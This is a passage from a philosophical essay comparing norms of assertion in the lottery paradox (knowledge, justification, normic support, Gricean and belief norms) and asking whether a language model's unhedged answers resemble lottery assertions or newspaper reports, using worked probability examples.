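Martin Smith gave such an account in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010) and *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016). Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need an explanation for being false. Smith holds that evidence which makes a claim probable without giving it normic support does not justify believing it.

If the newspaper reported that the Bulls won but the Knicks did, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps a typesetter slipped or an agency sent out the wrong score. If the friend's ticket won, nothing need have gone wrong. One could describe how the winning ball rolled into the tube, but a win for this ticket needs no more explanation than a win for any other. So the newspaper's report normally supports "the Bulls won", but the odds do not support "your ticket lost" in this sense, even though they leave a smaller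 chance of error than the report does.

We can make the definition more exact by ranking the situations compatible with the evidence from most to least normal. The evidence supports *p* if some situation in which *p* is true is more normal than every situation in which *p* is false. This kind of support obeys the conjunction principle. If the evidence supports both *p* and *q*, then both are true in all the most normal situations, so the evidence supports *p and q*. Kyburg's contradiction does not arise, because a win for any one ticket is as normal as a win for any other. The evidence supports "one of the tickets will win" but does not support "this ticket will lose" for any ticket.

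Keeping the conjunction principle has a drawback that Timothy Williamson's account of safety shares. If each claim in the writer's long book has normic support, she is justified in believing that the whole book is correct, however improbable that is. DeRose's newspaper lottery is a further difficulty. If the reader had the one faulty copy, that would need no more explanation than anyone else having it, so his paper no longer gives normic support to "the Bulls won". Smith's condition then implies that he should stop believing it, although he still seems entitled to say it. One could answer that the printing procedure explains the error, but then the draw would equally explain a lottery win.

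Even so, normic support gives the usual verdicts in the ordinary ticket and newspaper cases. A justification norm that includes normic support forbids the friend's statement without referring to knowledge.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can still ask why a lack of normic support should stop anyone from asserting something, since the friend's evidence is better for betting than the newspaper reader's. A natural answer is that she can tell that this sort of evidence won't give her knowledge. If so, the justification norm's verdict on the lottery rests on a concern with knowledge. Willard-Kyle makes that concern explicit, while accommodating Lackey's point, by proposing that one should assert *p* only if one is in a position to know *p*. The hypochondriac satisfies this norm, because someone else with his evidence would know that he is healthy. The ticket holder's friend does not, because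 the odds wouldn't give knowledge to someone with a different psychology either. Smith could reply that the friend can't know because she isn't justified, and the lottery doesn't settle whether the lack of justification explains the lack of knowledge or the reverse.

### What the listener will take the speaker to mean

Hill and Schechter reject an assumption behind the knowledge norm and most justification norms. They think people can know from the odds that a ticket will lose, and that they often say so. In their example, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to take his lottery ticket into account. His friend Jerry tells him to be serious, since they both know he isn't going to win, which is a perfectly ordinary thing to say.

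The obvious objection is that a ticket always has a chance of winning, and one can't know something while there is a chance that it is false. Hill and Schechter reply that "chance" has two meanings here. If it means that a win is compatible with everything the ticket holder knows, nobody can claim that there is a chance without first assuming that he doesn't know he will lose. If it means that a win has a probability above zero, then there is a chance, but they think this is compatible with knowing that the ticket will lose.

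They explain the cases that do sound wrong using Paul Grice's work on how listeners draw conclusions by assuming that a speaker is trying to help. Suppose Mary holds one of ten million tickets for a prize of $5 million, and someone has offered her a penny for it. Multiplying the prize by the probability of winning gives the ticket an expected value of 50 cents, so Mary should keep it. If Carol tells her "Your ticket will lose", she implies that this is the most relevant thing she can tell Mary about the ticket. But Mary needs to consider the small chance of winning, and relying on Carol's remark would lead her to sell. The remark is therefore misleading even if Carol knows that it is true. Dan's ticket, by contrast, makes almost no difference to whether he can afford a boat, so he may as well treat his chance of winning as zero.

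Matthew Weiner combines the truth norm with another Gricean explanation, which starts from what the listener already knows. If the ticket holder knows that there are 20 million tickets, a friend who says "It lost" tells him nothing new unless she has found something out, so he assumes that she has. J. N. Williams also thinks that she may give the impression of having evidence besides the odds, but he points out that this evidence need not amount to knowledge. She might have glanced down the results without noticing his number, or heard from a fairly reliable person that somebody else won. That impression would explain, without a knowledge norm, why the holder is resentful when he learns that she had only the odds.

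These explanations differ when the listener does not know the odds. Suppose a man finds a ticket in an old coat and can't tell whether it belongs to a village raffle or a national lottery. His friend recognises it as one of 20 million and says "It lost". Her remark would be news to him even if she knew only the odds. If such remarks usually sound wrong because they tell listeners what they already know, this one should sound better. It doesn't seem to, and it is arguably worse, because he may throw the ticket away without being able to judge the risk. One could reply that people still expect someone who flatly says "It lost" to have seen the result. They probably do, but that expectation is a large part of what philosophers want to explain.

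Hill and Schechter's rule works better for the old coat. The man has to decide whether to keep the ticket, so the small chance of winning matters to him whether or not he has heard of it. The rule works less well for the newspaper, because it depends only on how much the small chance of error matters to the listener. Say one man has a ticket with one chance in 20 million of winning $5 million, and another has a betting slip that pays $2,500 if the Knicks won. If the paper reports that the Bulls won, and it reverses one score in 10,000, the slip has an expected value of 25 cents, the same as the ticket. A reader of the paper can surely tell the gambler "The Bulls won", but "Your ticket lost" still sounds wrong from someone who knows only the odds. Hill and Schechter could insist that the two remarks are equally misleading, but they would have to explain why people hear a difference.

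The sailboat conversation is harder for defenders of the knowledge norm to dismiss. Timothy Williamson, as quoted by Hinchman, allows that one can say "Your ticket didn't win" in a jocular tone, but he treats the tone as a sign that the speaker is not making a flat assertion. That reply doesn't fit Jerry, who is giving serious financial advice. A better reply is that Jerry also says he *knows* Dan won't win. He claims to know what he asserts, and a contextualist would say that the standard for both knowledge and assertion is low in this conversation. If so, the example is compatible with the knowledge norm but counts against the lottery argument's claim that nobody knows such things from the odds.

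J. N. Williams reports that he and many people he knows hear nothing improper even in the standard case. He compares it to reassuring a friend who fears that all the oxygen in the room will gather in one corner. "That won't happen" seems exactly right, while "That's very unlikely" would be poor comfort. But most people would also say they know the oxygen won't gather in one corner, so the comparison may show only that a tiny chance of being wrong does not always prevent knowledge.

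### Saying what one believes

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) defend the most radical of the rival views. They argue that people may assert what they believe, and that believing something takes much less than philosophers suppose. Their main example is an office lottery with 2,000 tickets. Claire has bought 500, and 1,500 colleagues, including Miriam, have bought one each. The probability that Miriam will lose is 0.9995. When Miriam says she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement, her colleague Lucy can tell her she is not going to win. If someone asks who will win, another colleague can answer "It'll be Claire", although the probability that Claire will win is only 0.25.

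Mandelkern and Dorst explain this by saying that people's beliefs follow their best guesses, and that a good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. "Somebody in the office will win" is certain but uninformative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false answer is worth nothing, a true answer that rules nobody out is worth 1, and correctly naming the winner is worth 5. The expected values are then as follows.

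- "Somebody in the office will win": 1 × 1 = 1
- "Claire will win": 0.25 × 5 = 1.25
- "Miriam will win": 0.0005 × 5 = 0.0025

"Claire will win" is the best answer. If naming the winner were worth only 3, that answer would be worth 0.75 and the cautious answer would be better. Mandelkern and Dorst think the right balance varies with the conversation, so that a witness under oath has to be more careful than a shop assistant telling a customer where to find the squash.

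They support the view with evidence about how people talk. "What do you think will happen?" is a normal way to get a flat answer such as "Joe will win". Someone who hears a flat claim may ask "Are you sure?" or "Do you know that?", but "Do you think that?" sounds hostile or pointless, as one would expect if speakers had to believe what they say but did not have to know it. A game-show contestant who has just admitted that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began can still answer "It started in 1760" when the host makes him guess. (It began in 1756.)

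The contestant is also a problem for the argument from Moore's paradox. He can say that he doesn't know the date and then give one, but he can't say "It started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". His answer was acceptable without knowledge, so a knowledge norm doesn't explain why the combination is odd. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life on it" is odd too, and a norm that explained this would have to demand something far stronger than knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers have to act as if they were certain within a single assertion, but they admit that they can't say why such a rule would exist.

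Defenders of stronger norms usually reply that the contestant is guessing and the colleagues are predicting, and that the rule for assertion applies to neither. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that these defenders need a way to tell guesses from assertions without already assuming that the two have different norms. An invitation to guess might mark the contestant's answer as a guess, but nobody invited Lucy to guess about Miriam's ticket.

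Mandelkern and Dorst's own account has difficulty explaining the contrast between "Your ticket lost" and "The Bulls won" when the second is based on a newspaper report. Each claim settles a yes-or-no question, so they are equally informative answers, and in a lottery of 20 million the ticket claim is more likely to be accurate. Giving accuracy more weight only favors the ticket claim further. Mandelkern and Dorst can add that in some conversations people expect one another to say only what they know, and that asking after the draw whether a ticket won usually starts such a conversation. This would explain the contrast, but only by applying a knowledge requirement to the case that the requirement was meant to explain. Willard-Kyle defends his norm only as a default, so the disagreement may be about whether speakers need knowledge unless something lowers the standard, or need only belief unless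 something raises it.

### Relevant alternatives and the listener's needs

McKinnon's explanation, the Non-Destabilizing Alternatives Theory, belongs to a family of theories on which a speaker has to rule out the relevant ways in which her claim could be false, but not every way. The possibility that the ticket won is relevant to "My ticket lost", and the odds do not rule it out. The theory is meant to permit "My car is in the driveway", but it is hard to say why the possibility of theft isn't equally relevant to that claim. A theft may be far more probable than a lottery win, and Hawthorne holds that people usually don't know that their parked cars are still where they left them.

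Hinchman judges an assertion by whether the speaker gives her listener what he needs to form a warranted belief. He imagines Sheila, who has a nut allergy, sharing a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes the taste of nuts. Her evidence may be good enough for her to tell Aaron that the muffin contains no nuts, even though she would not draw that conclusion for herself. Someone who has only the odds can't help any listener know that a lottery ticket lost. Hinchman concludes that asserting this from the odds alone is a sign of confusion as well as a mistake, because it is hard to see how the speaker could have judged the question settled.

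He contrasts her with Sally, who works at a television station and has overheard someone apparently in authority call the winner "she". Sally tells a man that his ticket has lost, because he must decide within the hour whether to let a neighbour move his furniture before he loses his house. Hinchman thinks her evidence may be enough for someone in his position, although the odds alone would not be. In a lottery of 20 million tickets, the overheard word can raise the probability that the man lost by at most 0.00000005, so its importance can't lie in the extra probability. But Hinchman assumes that nobody can learn from the odds alone that a ticket lost, which Hill and Schechter would dispute.

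### The verdicts compared

The table shows how each view applies to a friend who has only the odds and to a reader who has only the newspaper's report. Where a philosopher does not discuss one of these cases, the entry follows from the condition he or she proposes. The last column gives the verdict on a lottery assertion when the ticket lost.

| View | "Your ticket lost", from the odds | "The Bulls won", from the paper | A true lottery assertion |
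|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm, if odds don't give knowledge | Improper | Proper if the reader knows; a misprint makes it an excusable breach | Still improper |
| High-probability norm | Proper in a large enough lottery | Proper if the paper is reliable enough to reach the threshold | Proper, but not because it is true |
| Truth norm with a Gricean rule | Breaks the norm only if the ticket won | Breaks the norm only if the Bulls lost | Satisfies the norm, but may mislead about the speaker's grounds |
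| Justification norm, if odds justify belief | Proper | Proper, even with a misprint | Proper, but not because it is true |
| Justification norm with normic support | Improper | Proper, even with a misprint | Still improper |
| Hill and Schechter | Proper unless the small chance of winning matters to the listener's decision | Proper unless the small chance of a misprint matters in the same way | Can express knowledge and still mislead |
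| Mandelkern and Dorst | Proper if the speaker believes it and the conversation doesn't demand more | Proper on the same condition | Proper on the same condition, and a better result than a false one |
| McKinnon | Improper, because a win is a relevant alternative | Proper if a misprint is not a relevant alternative | Still improper |
| Hinchman | Improper, and a sign of confusion | Proper if the report is good enough for the listener's needs | Still improper |

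## The case that model claims are lottery assertions

The verdicts on "your ticket lost" apply to a language model's flat claims only if those claims rest on odds in the way the friend's claim does. The quickest argument that they do starts from sampling, the random draw of each token, which Keeling and Street (2024) describe as "a weighted lottery" in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. If a lottery picks every word, it may seem that every claim a model makes rests on odds, and so that every flat claim it makes is a lottery assertion.

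### The draw and the ticket

The draw determines which word the system writes, whereas the odds on a ticket measure how likely a statement is to be true. A teacher who knows fifty capital cities might roll dice to choose one for a quiz and then say "The capital of Peru is Lima". She has not made a lottery assertion, even though chance decided what she said, because she knows the capital from an atlas. Removing the draw doesn't improve a poor claim either, since a system that always picks the most probable token would still say that the dentist Kowalczyk was born in Poland, based only on his surname.

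One could repair the argument by treating the output probability as the model's confidence that the claim is true. A model that gives "1648" a probability of 0.7 would then be 70% confident of the treaty's date and would state it on that basis. Researchers often make this assumption. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), for example, treats probability as a model's degree of belief and finds that confidence is high when the prompt supplies relevant evidence and low when the evidence is irrelevant.

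Keeling and Street question the assumption. They think models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions, but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a second network that takes the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and predicts, better than chance, whether the sentence is true. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model has anything like a degree of belief. Even if it does, the usual methods may fail to measure it.

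One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts depend partly on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. If the network gives token *k* a score *x*ₖ, the system turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one evens out the differences. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives 1648 a probability of 0.7, 1658 a probability of 0.2 and 1684 a probability of 0.1. At T = 0.5 the figure for 1648 rises to 0.91, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.52. If the counts measured confidence, a user could make the model surer of its history by turning a dial. A common sampling method, top-p, has a similar effect because it discards the less probable tokens before the draw. With the cut-off at 0.6, the system in this example would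 write "1648" every time.

Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off avoids these distortions, since it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. But they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting counts reflect the model's confidence.

Another method is to ask the model whether a claim is true and look at the probability of "Yes". But that is the probability of a token, whereas a credence is about a proposition. Keeling and Street use the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" as an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "Yes" 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.15 and irrelevant words 0.05. They consider three rules for deriving a credence from such figures.

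- Take the probability of "Yes" alone, which gives 0.60. This leaves out "Sure", which means the same thing.
- Add up every token that means yes, which gives 0.70. The corresponding total for "No" is 0.10, so the two sides do not add up to 1.
- Divide the total for yes by the total for yes and no together, which gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. This ignores "Probably", although it is a perfectly good answer to the question.

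A rule that included "Probably" would have to combine the word's probability with the degree of confidence it expresses, and there is no obvious way to do that. Rephrasing the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the figures, although the meaning is the same.

A better method of measurement might answer these doubts, but the argument would still be incomplete, because confidence below 100% doesn't show that a claim rests on odds alone. DeRose's newspaper reader can be 99.99% confident that the Bulls won, and nobody concludes that he is in the ticket holder's position.

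### Reliability across many answers

A better argument rests on the user's evidence rather than on sampling. Suppose tests have shown that a model correctly answers 95% of questions of a certain kind. A user asks a new question of that kind and gets an unhedged answer. The 95% describes the whole class of answers, so it applies equally to true and false ones, just as the odds against winning are the same for every lottery ticket, including the winner. If she has no other evidence about this particular answer, she seems to be relying on odds.

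Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, relies on a similar point. He asks what would entitle even a reliable chatbot to answer yes or no when a citizen wants to know whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Some methods for measuring and limiting a model's errors can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that a set of candidate answers contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Jülich observes that such guarantees are often "distributional or relative to a reference class", and that the same is true of a system's general reliability. Both cover many cases without showing that the answer to the citizen's question is correct.

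Jülich quotes Saxena's *Assertion without a speaker* (2026) for the claim that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a given output. He also associates Saxena with the view that believing a model is like reading a gauge rather than taking a person's word. If that is right, the user can't defer to a speaker who has grounds for the answer, and must rely instead on the instrument's track record and whatever connects this reading to the facts.

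A claim is a lottery assertion only if it lacks a ground of its own, so it is not enough to show that reliability belongs to the process that produced it. A thermometer's 95% reliability is also measured across a class of readings, yet each reading normally depends on the temperature in the room. Likewise, a newspaper's rate of misprints belongs to a class of reports, but someone who reads in it that the Bulls won may still say that they did.

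That condition can mean that the output shows the user no grounds, or that nothing about the subject helped produce it. Jülich is mainly concerned with the first meaning, because he wants citizens to be able to identify and challenge the grounds of a public verdict. But a printed basketball score also shows no grounds, and it is not a lottery assertion, so the comparison with the ticket requires the second meaning.

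Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains how an output can be true but poorly connected to what made it true. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It has strong support when it comes from a calibrated test whose logs and standards would expose an error, but weak support when a model trained only on text produces it because such numbers suit that kind of report. The truth conditions are the same in both cases. Reynolds adds that a citation a model composes from textual patterns may likewise happen to be correct.

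He does not think that everything a text-trained model produces is like this. People check and correct the records that go into the training text, and the effects of those corrections can survive in the model. But once training is over, a new fact cannot reach the output without a search tool, a sensor or something similar. A model without such tools that names the mayor of a town would give the same name if she had resigned yesterday. If the model can look up the town's website, its answer may depend on the current facts. Whether a claim resembles a lottery assertion can therefore vary with the tools attached to the model, even when the model and the sentence stay the same.

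The argument is stronger if it relies on the user's inability to tell these answers apart. Suppose that of 100 flat answers, 90 are recalled answers, one of them false, and 10 are base-rate answers, four of them false. The model is right 95 times in 100. The user can't see which kind of answer she has received, so for her each one has a 0.95 probability of being true. The training text contained information about the subject of most of the answers, but she can't tell whether it did for the one she received.

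A newspaper could put its readers in the same position. Suppose it gets nine scores in ten from an agency, the night editor guesses the rest from the teams' records, and the paper prints them all in the same type. A reader who knew this would have good reason to say "The paper says the Bulls won" instead of "The Bulls won", even on a day when the agency had supplied the score. The two main accounts of the lottery can differ on whether this reader knows that the Bulls won. His belief is sensitive, because if the Bulls had lost, the agency would have reported it. But if the editor could easily have had to guess that score, the reader could easily have formed a false belief in the same way, so on a natural reading his belief is not safe. A critic of language models who relies on safety has to accept that a user can lack knowledge even when the model's answer depends on the right facts.

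Who makes the claim also matters. Jülich notes that even if models cannot assert anything themselves, some of their outputs may count as proxy assertions, made on behalf of people who authorise or adopt them. A company that publishes its model's answers as its own without checking them knows little more than the user does. It may have measured the 95% accuracy rate, but it can't tell whether a given answer is among the 5% that are wrong.

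### A woman's birthday

A model's claim is most like a claim about a lottery ticket when only a base rate supports it. Suppose a model's training text contained nothing about a certain woman's birthday, and the model says "She was not born on 3 March". If all days are equally likely and we ignore leap years, the claim has a probability of 364/365, or about 0.997, of being true, but nothing about the woman herself supports it. The model could equally have said the same of any other day. If it had said so of every day, exactly one of its 365 statements would have been false, just as one ticket wins in a lottery of 365.

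If 365 possibilities seem too few, the example can use a longer number. "The last six digits of her passport number are not 482913" has a probability of 0.999999 if all endings are equally likely. As with the lottery, one can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1 without learning anything about her.

The philosophers' tests mostly give the same results as they do for the ticket. The claim is insensitive, since the model would have made it even if the woman had been born on 3 March. It also lacks normic support, because a birthday on 3 March would need no more explanation than one on any other day. Whether the claim is safe, however, may depend on the woman, even when the model's grounds are the same. It may be unsafe for a woman born late on 2 March, who could easily have been born a few hours later, but safe for one born in September, who could hardly have been born on 3 March. One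 could avoid this difference by requiring that the same procedure could not easily produce a false claim about any woman or day. But a similarly broad requirement implied that the reader in DeRose's newspaper lottery did not know that the Bulls had won.

The figure of 0.997 holds only if the question carries no information about the woman's birthday. A user who asks "Was she born on 3 March?" may have picked that date because they vaguely remember a birthday party. The chance that the woman was born that day is then much higher than 1 in 365, so the chance that a flat "no" is correct is lower than 0.997.

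An invented birthday is a different sort of failure from a lottery assertion, because the odds do not support it. If a model has no record of a woman's birthday, its claim that "She was born on 3 March" has a probability of about 0.003. Lottery assertions are usually true, which makes them harder to notice than the fabrications people call hallucinations. Many will be negative claims, because most people were not born on a given day, have not held a given office and have not won a given prize.

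Prizes need more care, because the absence of a report can be evidence. Suppose 1 in 100 poets of a certain standing wins a national prize, and the training text would have mentioned 99% of the wins. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a poet won although no text mentions it is

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0001.

The lack of any mention of a win reduces the chance that she won from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. For a local prize, if the texts would have mentioned only 10% of wins, the chance falls only to about 1 in 111, barely below the base rate. So "She never won the national prize" can rest on evidence about her, because people would have reported a win and nobody did, while "She never won the local prize" rests almost entirely on how rare such prizes are.

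This defence works only if the model's answer depends on the absence of reports that she won the national prize. A model might answer that she never won because most people don't, and it might have given the same answer even if a few texts had reported her victory. Its claim would then be no better grounded than the one about her birthday. Both ways of reaching the answer can produce the same sentence, and the example does not show how often models use either.

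### What the norms imply for the birthday claim

If odds alone do not give knowledge, then under the knowledge norm the model should not say flatly that she was not born on 3 March, even when the claim is true, as it is for 364 women in 365. But this depends on what counts as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues include Crispin Sartwell's definition of knowledge as simply true belief. Sartwell excludes lucky guesses because he does not count a guess as a belief. On his view, if the model can believe the claim, it would know the claim whenever the claim is true, and the knowledge norm would permit the model to assert it.

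*Knowledge from Probability* (2021) discusses a more formal account that also allows some knowledge to come from odds. Suppose Alice holds 999 lottery tickets and each of a million other entrants holds 1,000. With a threshold of 0.99, the account implies that if Alice will in fact lose, someone who has only this information can know that she will, because she is slightly less likely to win than anyone else. By the same reasoning, a model could know that a woman was not born on 29 February, the least likely date, but could not know the same about 3 March.

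*Knowledge from Probability* calls the result about Alice odd and considers a stricter principle that also requires an outcome to be far less likely than the alternatives, which at the same threshold means at most a hundredth as likely. 29 February is about a quarter as likely as any other date, so the stricter principle rules out knowledge of that claim as well.

The high-probability norm permits the birthday claim at a threshold of 0.99 but not at 0.999, and permits the passport claim at both. The truth norm permits whichever claims are true. A justification norm permits the birthday claim if odds can justify belief and forbids it if justification requires normic support. Willard-Kyle's norm forbids it if nobody with the same evidence would be in a position to know it. On McKinnon's approach, it is improper if a birthday on 3 March is a relevant possibility, which it surely is when the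 user has asked about that date. Hinchman would object that the model has given the user nothing from which she could learn the answer.

For Hill and Schechter, much depends on why the user is asking. If she is wondering whether to bring a cake to the office on 3 March, she can probably treat the small chance as zero. But if she is tracing everyone born at a hospital on 3 March because of a medical error that day, the unqualified answer could lead her to rule out the person she needs to find.

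Mandelkern and Dorst would permit the claim in a relaxed conversation if the model believed it, but Keeling and Street regard it as unsettled whether models have what belief requires. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) finds that the speakers that models simulate fit a belief norm better than a justification norm, but this does not show that the models themselves believe anything.

### The objection from human memory and perception

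One might reply that people form beliefs by statistical processes too. The brain combines noisy signals from the eyes with expectations drawn from experience, and memory fills gaps with what usually happens. If a model's claims are lottery assertions because a statistical process produced them, then so is a person's claim that "There's a cup on the table", and people could properly assert very little.

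The reply works against the argument from sampling, which counts every claim as a lottery assertion whatever supports it. It has some force against the argument from reliability, since eyesight also has an error rate across many cases. But a person who sees a cup is normally responding to that cup, and she can touch it if she has doubts. Reynolds points out that perception, action, memory, testimony and practical failure have repeatedly corrected one another. A model without such checks can't use them to find its mistakes, though a search tool or a program to run can supply some of them.

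The birthday case still holds despite the objection because it does not depend on any difference between brains and computers. A person who knew nothing about the woman and said "She was not born on 3 March" would also be making a lottery assertion. People may do this without noticing. Someone who "remembers" that her old doctor had a diploma on the wall may be relying on what doctors' offices usually contain. If so, her claim is no better grounded than the model's claim about the birthday.

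## The case that model claims are more like newspaper reports

The birthday claim is a lottery assertion because no information about the woman's birthday reached the model. But much of what people ask chatbots concerns subjects that writers have described thousands of times, and models learned from what they wrote. A defender of models can argue that a model's unhedged answers on such subjects depend on the facts in much the same way as a newspaper report does.

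### From the fact to the answer

Australia's capital is a good example because it was nearly at Dalgety, a small town in New South Wales. Parliament chose a site there in 1904, then switched to the Canberra area in 1908. Suppose a user asks what the capital is, and a model with no search tool answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The defender explains the answer in four steps.

1. Parliament chose Canberra, and the government moved there.
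2. People therefore wrote atlases, news stories and school pages that call Canberra the capital.
3. Training on those texts adjusted the model's weights so that "Canberra" gets a high probability after such a question.
4. The system writes "Canberra", and the user believes it.

If parliament had kept to Dalgety, the atlases would name Dalgety, the model would answer "Dalgety", and the user would not believe that the capital is Canberra. Her belief is therefore sensitive, unlike that of the ticket holder's friend, who has no information from the draw. There is some experimental support for the step from texts to answers. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model retrained without the relevant documents did much worse on questions that many documents had covered, though removing texts is different from making them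 name another town.

Sensitivity also depends on how the claim would have become false, since a model with no search tool would miss a recent change. A sudden change of capital is unlikely for Australia but not for every country. The mathematics magazine Plus discusses ChatGPT's answer that the capital of Equatorial Guinea is Malabo, which left open the possibility that the capital had already moved. If the most likely way for "Malabo" to be false is a recent move, the answer is insensitive, because the model would have given it anyway. Someone who learned the capitals at school and doesn't follow the news would also give the old answer.

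The argument doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a witness or an instrument. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks it is neither, since theories of testimony assume a human speaker and theories of instruments deal with signs and readings instead of sentences. But he describes Millar's account, on which a driver can learn from a fuel gauge because the amount of fuel causes the reading. A newspaper report also has a cause of this kind. Freiman points out that if the driver has no idea how the gauge works, the mechanism can hardly be part of her justification. Most chatbot users are in the same position with respect to training, as are most newspaper readers with respect to how a score gets from the arena to the page.

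*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) objects that a model deals only in likely sequences of words. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing that a claim is true. A defender of the newspaper comparison can accept this, because a newspaper page knows nothing either and readers still learn the score from it. However, people who knew the score wrote and checked the page, while nobody checked the model's answer about Canberra before the user saw it. If the knowledge norm requires that someone behind the claim know it to be true, the obvious candidates are the people who wrote the training texts.

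### Traces and base rates

Suppose that 97% of the texts that name Australia's capital name Canberra, and that 97% of the people called Kowalczyk in the training text were born in Poland. The Canberra figure is a trace, meaning that the fact itself helped to produce it. If the capital were Dalgety, very few texts would name Canberra. The Kowalczyk figure is a base rate. If the dentist Kowalczyk had been born in Chicago, the figure would be the same, because he isn't one of the people counted.

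Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, makes the difference clearer. For a claim *p* and evidence *E*,

odds of *p* given *E* = prior odds of *p* × P(*E* | *p*) / P(*E* | not-*p*).

In the dentist's case, the information about other Kowalczyks sets the prior odds that he was born in Poland. The model has no further evidence that would be more likely if he had been born there than if he hadn't, so those odds don't change. The ticket holder's friend is in the same position. The number of tickets sets her prior odds, and she has learned nothing that would be more likely if this ticket had lost than if it had won.

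Reports that Canberra is the capital do change the odds that it is. Suppose ten towns, including Canberra, are equally likely to be the capital, and a writer names the right one with probability 0.91 and each wrong one with probability 0.01. The prior odds for Canberra are 1 to 9. One report naming Canberra multiplies them by 0.91/0.01, or 91, which brings them to about 10 to 1. A second, independent report brings them to about 920 to 1. If the second writer copied the first, the odds stay at about 10 to 1, because she would have written "Canberra" whether or not it was true.

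Turri, in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, makes a related distinction between "outside" information, about a base rate in a population, and "inside" information, about a particular item. The reports about Canberra seem closer to inside information, although Turri has in mind information about an item's propensity to turn out one way or another.

A model stores both traces of particular reports and base rates in its weights, but they are still different kinds of evidence, just as birth certificates and national averages are when a registry office keeps them on one disk. A model's recalled answer resembles testimony because people reported the fact, and it resembles memory because the information remains after the individual reports are gone. Human memory may work similarly, since someone who has come across "Canberra" hundreds of times usually remembers that it is Australia's capital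 but doesn't remember any of the occasions.

The essay *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, which discusses GPT-4 and Claude 3, suggests that when a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, the answer is something like a majority vote among training documents. Each document's vote is weighted by its relevance and by whether it resembles sources that proved truthful in later training. The essay compares this with the many people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem but have never worked through the proof. It presents these ideas as partly speculative and says the comparison to voting is too simple, because models can also do some reasoning internally.

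Even when the training text contains a trace, the model's answer may not depend on it. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes medical classifiers that learned to recognise disease from annotations in the margins of the images. It also reports Vandenburgh's view that a model yields knowledge only if it registers the right features and would still predict accurately in counterfactual situations. Suppose the training text included several biographies of a Kowalczyk who was born in Kraków, but the model answered "Poland" only because of the surname. The answer would be true and the biographies would support it, but the model would still have relied on the base rate for that surname.

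### A model with a known share of errors

DeRose's newspaper lottery can be adapted to a model that makes random mistakes. Suppose that for every national capital, a model gives the right name a probability of 0.999, and the system draws its answer at random according to the model's probabilities. One answer in 1,000 will be wrong, and its wording won't show it. A user who knows this asks for Australia's capital and reads "Canberra".

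Her belief that the capital is Canberra is sensitive, because if the capital were Dalgety, the model would almost certainly have answered "Dalgety". Her belief that this answer is not one of the errors is insensitive, because she would still believe it if the answer were one. If the case is like DeRose's, she can flatly assert that the capital is Canberra but not that this answer isn't one of the errors, which is a lottery proposition. *DeRose On Lotteries* (Baumann 2020) defends the idea that people can know lottery propositions, and if he is right, she may know both. That would avoid the difficulty DeRose admits in the newspaper lottery, where someone who knows the score could infer that his copy is correct.

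A general claim about the model may be easier to defend. DeRose notices that people in the newspaper lottery go back and forth about "My paper's accurate". If they mean the copy in their hands, they don't seem to know that it's accurate. If they mean the paper they read every day, a keen sports fan does seem to know, since she would have noticed frequent mistakes. Likewise, a user who has checked hundreds of a model's answers about capitals can say that it is accurate about capitals, but not that today's answer isn't the one-in-a-thousand error. A user who has never checked any doesn't have this reason for making either claim.

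Martin Smith's account of justification gives a less favourable result. An unlucky draw of a token needs no more explanation than any other draw, so once the user knows about the random errors, the answer no longer gives normic support to "The capital is Canberra". This problem would disappear if the system always picked the most probable token, because a wrong answer would then need an explanation, perhaps in the training text.

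A claim can also be sensitive without being reliable enough to assert. Suppose a model gives the right year for a treaty 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over thirty other years, so that each wrong year comes up 1% of the time. If a treaty of 1648 had dated from 1658, the model would have had only a 1% chance of answering "1648". A user who believes that answer would therefore almost certainly not have believed it if it were false. Yet few people would want unqualified claims from a source that is wrong three times in ten. DeRose treats insensitivity as one thing that stops people from attributing knowledge, so a sensitive belief can still fall short of knowledge for other reasons. The model's claim about the treaty is not a lottery assertion, but it is too unreliable to make without qualification.

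### Inventions from the same process

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that someone can learn from a newspaper, but not from the long odds, that his lottery ticket lost. He denies that chatbots are like newspapers in this respect. He argues that knowledge requires safety, and that a source can be reliable without being safe. A parachute that opens 99% of the time may come close to failing on every jump, so nobody should trust it. A respected newspaper takes great care over lottery results, so its readers could not easily be misled. A chatbot is usually right, but the same process also produces fabrications, including references to works that do not exist.

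Pritchard thinks these inventions differ from an expert's mistakes because a confused expert is trying to be accurate. He borrows the phrase "epistemic indifference" from Johan Fredrikzon to describe the chatbot, which tends to give true answers only because it learned to imitate experts' answers. He concludes that people don't gain knowledge by trusting a chatbot, however often it is right.

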